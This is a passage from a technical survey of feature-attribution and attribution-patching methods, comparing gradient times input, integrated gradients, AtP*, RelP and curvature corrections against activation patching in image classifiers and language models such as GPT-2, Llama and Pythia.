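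Their Proposition 4 says that none of the methods they studied can pass for every n unless the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. For example, let f = x₁ · x₂, with both inputs at 1. Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so each score must be 1 to pass at n = 1. Removing both also lowers it by only 1, so the scores must sum to 1 to pass at n = 2. Gradient times input gives (1, 1), which passes only at n = 1, while integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), which passes only at n = 2.

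If g(x) is the drop in output when one feature goes from x to zero and the others stay fixed, gradient times input passes at n = 1 for every input only if x · g′(x) = g(x). The solutions are straight lines through zero, possibly with a kink there. Passing at n = 2 also rules out products between features.

Since a perfect pass is out of reach, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of features and correlated the summed scores with the actual change in output, then averaged over about 1,000 samples per dataset. The results, from 2017, varied by network:

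- On an MNIST network with tanh units, gradient times input came closest of the gradient methods to Occlusion-1. The slope at the input was apparently close to the average slope between zero and the input.
- On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Ancona and colleagues link this to the speckle in the maps.
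- On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n, because the network was nearly linear.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Zeroing pixels creates pictures unlike any the network saw in training, so the output may drop just because the picture is unusual. One remedy is to remove the top-ranked pixels from every picture in the dataset and train a new network on the altered pictures. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels mattered.

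Kim and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 in 2019, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training three networks for each fraction. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.541 for gradient times input and 0.556 for random removal. Only RectGrad did better, at 0.539. The plain gradient scored 0.557 and SmoothGrad 0.554, so neither was clearly different from random removal.

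With retraining, however, the test shows whether the removed pixels contained information about the class that a new network could have used. The original network may have relied on other pixels.

### Tables of data

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) compared attribution methods on seven tabular datasets, including credit, medical and criminal justice records. It used infidelity, a measure of how badly the scores predict the change in output when the inputs change, so lower values are better.

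Among nine existing methods, gradient times input ranked between joint first and sixth across seven datasets. Integrated gradients beat it on five, usually by a small margin, such as 12.01 against 12.85 on the COMPAS criminal justice data. The two tied on one dataset, and gradient times input was slightly ahead on the other. SmoothGrad was worse than gradient times input on all seven. The comparison had no random control, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods beats chance.

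Dejl and colleagues also built synthetic datasets in which they knew the correct scores. Their own method, CAFE, did best in every experiment at its most sensitive setting. They designed it for features that cancel each other, as in ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) with both inputs at 1. The second feature cuts the output from 0.9 to zero, but gradient times input gives both features a score of zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule do the same with a zero baseline, because the unit stays off all the way from the baseline to the input. Dejl and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of neurons in plain feed-forward networks took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss.

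### Words in large language models

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested gradient times input on Llama and Mistral models. They zeroed word embeddings at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The sufficiency test was more likely to keep high-scoring words, so a good method should leave the prediction close to the original. The comprehensiveness test was more likely to zero those words, so a good method should change the prediction a lot.

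An older version of this test favoured methods whose scores were high overall. On film reviews, it kept 80 words on average with random scores and 19 with gradient times input, so random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.086. Huang and Chan therefore rescale the scores so that the test keeps the same expected share of words for every method, and combine the results for shares from 5% to 95%.

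These are averages over five datasets, three for classification and two for text generation. Higher scores are always better, and the ranks include the random control.

| Test | Gradient times input | Random scores | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, two smaller models (7 and 8 billion parameters) | 0.504 and 0.467 | 0.427 and 0.365 | joint 2nd and joint 1st of 9 |
| Sufficiency, 70-billion-parameter Llama | 0.595 | 0.510 | 4th of 8 |
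| Comprehensiveness, two smaller models | 0.878 and 0.493 | 0.779 and 0.499 | joint 3rd and 8th of 9 |
| Comprehensiveness, 70-billion-parameter Llama | 0.372 | 0.377 | 6th of 8 |

Gradient times input clearly beats random scores on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, it falls below them for two of the three models, but by margins too small to mean much. It clearly beats them on comprehensiveness only for the third model, largely because of one question-answering dataset, BoolQ. On both film review datasets, random scores did slightly better for that model.

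Part of the problem may be that the model's attention patterns change when words are missing. When Huang and Chan kept the attention patterns from the original input, gradient times input beat random scores on all four averages for the two smaller models, though one margin was only 0.009.

Multiplying by the input made little difference to the averages in the table. The plain gradient scored within 0.004 of gradient times input on all four averages for the smaller models, and did slightly better on the largest one. With the original attention patterns kept, the gap stayed below 0.01 on three of the four averages, but on comprehensiveness for Mistral the plain gradient scored 0.644 against 0.611. Integrated gradients wasn't consistently better and took about ten times as long (6.45 seconds per film review against 0.63 on the smaller Llama model). The tests require scores between 0 and 1, so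 they measure how important a word is but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

Huang and Chan also ran a more traditional test on the three classification datasets, removing words in order of their scores and recording how often the model's answer flipped. Gradient times input beat random order too, by 0.265 to 0.231 on Llama and 0.260 to 0.238 on Mistral. It ranked fifth of nine on both models.

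### The dispute over removal

Zeroed embeddings are not natural text, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that this limits their tests. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show how much the removal method can matter. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, and checked how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. Deletion leaves broken text, while replacement keeps the length but may add misleading words.

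On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model beat random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The explanation would therefore look faithful under deletion but worse than chance under replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's scores did better with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%).

With deletion, gradient scores had win rates below 50% against random tokens for five of the seven models on SST-2, a set of short film review sentences. On this set, the gradient tended to favour words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. But gradient scores also had the highest win rate in the English tests, 97.2%, for a Llama 3.1 model on the sentence task, and the rate was still 90.1% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty's gradient method may not include the multiplication by the input, so these results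 are only indirect evidence about gradient times input. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two kinds of removal, always with a random control, and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

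## How well does the same approximation work inside language models?

Researchers also apply gradient times input to a language model's internal components, which is called attribution patching. They can check each estimate by replacing the component's activation and running the rest of the model. In these checks, the approximation is often good for attention heads, which move information between words, but can fail completely for larger parts of the model.

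### From activation patching to attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains the method with two prompts. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The output to explain is the pre-softmax score for "Mary" minus the pre-softmax score for "John".

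Activation patching finds the activations that account for the difference:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt, but replace one activation with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record how far the output moves towards "Mary".

The prompts differ by one word, so processing common to both, such as working out that a name comes next, largely cancels out. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, Nanda found that the information about who gives the bag stays at that name's position in the early layers and moves to the final word around layers 7 and 8.

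Each replacement needs its own forward pass, and attribution patching avoids this by estimating the result. If M(a) is the output as a function of one activation a, and a′ is the replacement, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

with the gradient taken at the original activation a. An activation is usually a vector, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In Nanda's example, a comes from the second prompt and a′ from the first.

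If the replacement is zero, the estimate becomes −a · ∂M/∂a. This is gradient times activation with the sign reversed, because it estimates the change from removing the activation.

Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass to cover every activation in the model. In Nanda's example, patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four, or about 30,000 times less. The difference is larger for single neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

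Researchers had already used the same expansion to prune networks, as in Mozer and Smolensky's work from the 1980s. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used it to decide which feature maps (the grids of activations that individual filters produce) to delete from image classifiers. They multiplied each map by the gradient of the training loss, averaged the products over the map and took the absolute value.

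Without the absolute value, the scores would tend to average out to zero over the data, because the gradients in a trained network do. An older method, Optimal Brain Damage, ignored the first-order term for that reason and used second derivatives. Molchanov and colleagues found that their implementation of Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute scores as the first-order method. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later used the first-order score to look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour.

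In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy extended attribution patching to the connections between components. Every component in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later components read. A connection's score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

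### Which components it estimates well

In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found the approximation good for the outputs of attention heads, and for the queries, keys and values inside them. Queries and keys determine which words a head reads from, and values are what it reads. The approximation was bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. (MLP layers process each position separately.)

Nanda's explanation is that replacing one head's output changes only a small part of the residual stream, while replacing the whole stream is a large change. The first MLP layer seems to work as an extension of the word embeddings. Embeddings represent a fixed set of separate words, so the slope at one name may be a poor guide to the effect of switching to another.

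Nanda's evidence was a set of scatter plots for one model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, measured the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts like the John and Mary pair. These are four of them:

| Model | Attention outputs | Residual stream | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.753 | 0.195 |
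| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.740 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.391 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.230 | 0.471 |

The GPT-2 Small results match Nanda's, but the pattern doesn't hold in every model. The approximation works badly for attention outputs in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B, and it works well for MLP outputs in Gemma.

### Normalisation and products

The residual stream is a problem partly because transformers normalise it before a layer reads it. Normalisation subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its spread, so doubling the vector v changes nothing downstream of that step:

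f(kv) = f(v)

Differentiating with respect to k, as for Euler's identity, gives

Σᵢ vᵢ · ∂f/∂vᵢ = 0

The derivative along v is zero, so the gradient times input scores sum to zero whatever the output is. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that the sum is not exactly zero in practice, because normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The scores before the layer sum to ε / (variance + ε) times the sum of the scores after it, and this fraction is usually tiny.

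Consider a simplified normalisation that only divides a vector by its length, and take the first entry of the result as the output. For v = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the scores are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero even though the output is 0.6.

Replacing v with (4, 3) raises the output by 0.2, to 0.8, and attribution patching estimates the change as 0.224. Replacing v with (8, 6) raises the output by the same amount, but the estimate doubles to 0.448.

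This helps explain a result that surprised Nanda. The final normalisation made estimates for patching the whole residual stream inaccurate near the last layer, even though little computation remains there and the approximation should have been easy. Estimates for a single head's output are less affected because that output is usually almost perpendicular to the rest of the stream.

Products cause a different error. An attention head multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on earlier activations. As in the example of x₁ · x₂, gradient times input credits each factor with the full product. That score is exact when only one factor is patched, but if a single earlier activation supplies both factors, the output is its square and the score is twice the output, as it was for x². Ali and colleagues show that the error in an attention head's credit depends on how the attention scores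 and the inputs vary together, so some heads get too much credit and others too little.

To fix this, they treat the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient times input as usual. In the example, holding the length at 5 gives scores of 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output. The modified scores did better than the existing methods on most of their text, image and molecule tasks. However, holding the attention weights constant means that the scores omit any effect an input has through those weights.

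### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues searched Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters for important components that attribution patching misses. They found two main causes of these misses.

The approximation can fail when attention saturates. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of that key's match with the query, so it saturates as the gates in recurrent networks do. If the sigmoid's input falls from 5 to −5, the weight drops by 0.987, but the slope at 5 predicts a drop of only 0.066.

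The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each replaced query or key. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights, so the linear approximation starts after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

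AtP* reduces this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the estimate is close to 10, so the average can't be close to zero. The extra backward passes are less useful over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

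The evidence for cancellation is mixed. Of the three neurons with the worst misses that this step corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so either its effects cancelled in some other way or something else caused the miss.

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to make a shortlist of components, then check each one with activation patching. An unimportant component on the shortlist only wastes a forward pass, but this check can't catch an important component that was left off. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

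### Replacing the gradient with LRP

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. For linear layers, the basic LRP rule gives the same result as gradient times input, so the changes are in the other layers. RelP holds the normalisation factor constant, as Ali and colleagues do, and replaces an activation function's slope with its output divided by its input. In models that multiply two activations in their MLP layers, it halves the credit to avoid counting the product twice. RelP still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

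On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. It also improved the residual stream and MLP results in all eight models. The correlation for attention outputs usually rose less, and in GPT-2 Small it fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use a special rule for attention in these tests.

The approximation still did poorly on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, with correlations between 0.549 and 0.622. All these results come from the name task, and correlation is unaffected by errors that scale every estimate by the same factor.

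### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = a′ − a, the error of attribution patching is

½ · δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. For f(x) = x², going from 3 to 0 gives a first-order estimate of −18. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ · 2 · 9 = 9, which brings the estimate to the true change of −9.

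H would be enormous for a language model, but the correction requires only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass. In practice, the corrected method took nearly three times as long as plain attribution patching. If the replacement is far from the original activation, the correction can be split into several steps. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

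Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from curvature in the rest of the network, not at the patched component. They compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the model's output as that neuron's input changes, and found a correlation of only 0.04. Corrections based on the activation function alone left errors above 750%.

The conclusion has to be right for attention-head outputs, since there is no nonlinearity at the point they patch. But their own results suggest that it is wrong for MLP neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them after it. Both patches have the same true effect, so most of the error in the first case seems to come from the activation function. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after it for this reason.

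The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the John and Mary task. In the factual recall task, a random token replaces one token of the prompt.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
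| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the replacement was too far away for one quadratic correction. On factual recall, even five steps barely helped. Integrated gradients did no better there, with an error of 40.57% on Gemma using ten steps per head. Integrated gradients should give the exact effect with enough steps, so either ten are far too few or the error has another source.

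A correction can move an important component up the ranking even when it removes only part of the error. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while the one-step correction estimated 0.404 and ranked it 12th.

A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a warning that the estimate may be far off. In Pythia-410M, flagging components where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

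### Measuring a few components exactly

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduced another correction, Guided-AP, which relies on many components' errors having the same sign on a given prompt. Guided-AP runs activation patching on a small sample of components, finds the median error and adds it to the estimates for all the unmeasured ones. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

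In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, using 256 exact measurements per layer reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time measuring only the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

A component's errors can also be similar across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues used measurements from earlier prompts to correct each head's estimated average effect on new ones. On factual recall, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, much more than the second-order correction did on that task in other models. But on the name task, it increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%.

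### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

Researchers often use these scores to choose a circuit, then patch everything outside it. The circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before. Accurate scores for individual components don't guarantee this, because the effect of patching many components at once may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Replacing one at a time changes nothing, so activation patching gives both a score of zero, but a circuit that lacks both heads fails. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when a head that copies the name is removed. Nanda points out that attribution patching may score such a redundant head as important even though replacing it has little effect. That is an error in estimating the head's individual effect, but it could help someone looking for the whole circuit.

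Zhang and Wang's results for Gemma-2-2B on the name task show how much the rankings can differ. The circuit columns score connections instead of heads. "Recovery" is how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers, and "deviation" is how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's.

| Method | Error on top five heads (lower is better) | Circuit recovery (higher is better) | Circuit deviation (lower is better) |
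|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 16.53% | 1.28 | 0.045 |
| One-step correction | 9.07% | 1.35 | 0.051 |
| Five-step correction | 6.58% | 2.15 | 0.054 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.63% | 3.29 | 0.054 |

Plain attribution patching has the largest error on individual heads but the lowest circuit deviation. Integrated gradients has by far the best recovery. But the circuit test uses a version of it that changes all components together, while the head test changes one at a time.

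This was the least favourable of six circuit tests for the five-step correction. In the other five, the correction beat attribution patching and integrated gradients on both circuit measures. GIM shows the opposite mismatch. It was designed for circuit faithfulness, but it was less accurate than attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks.
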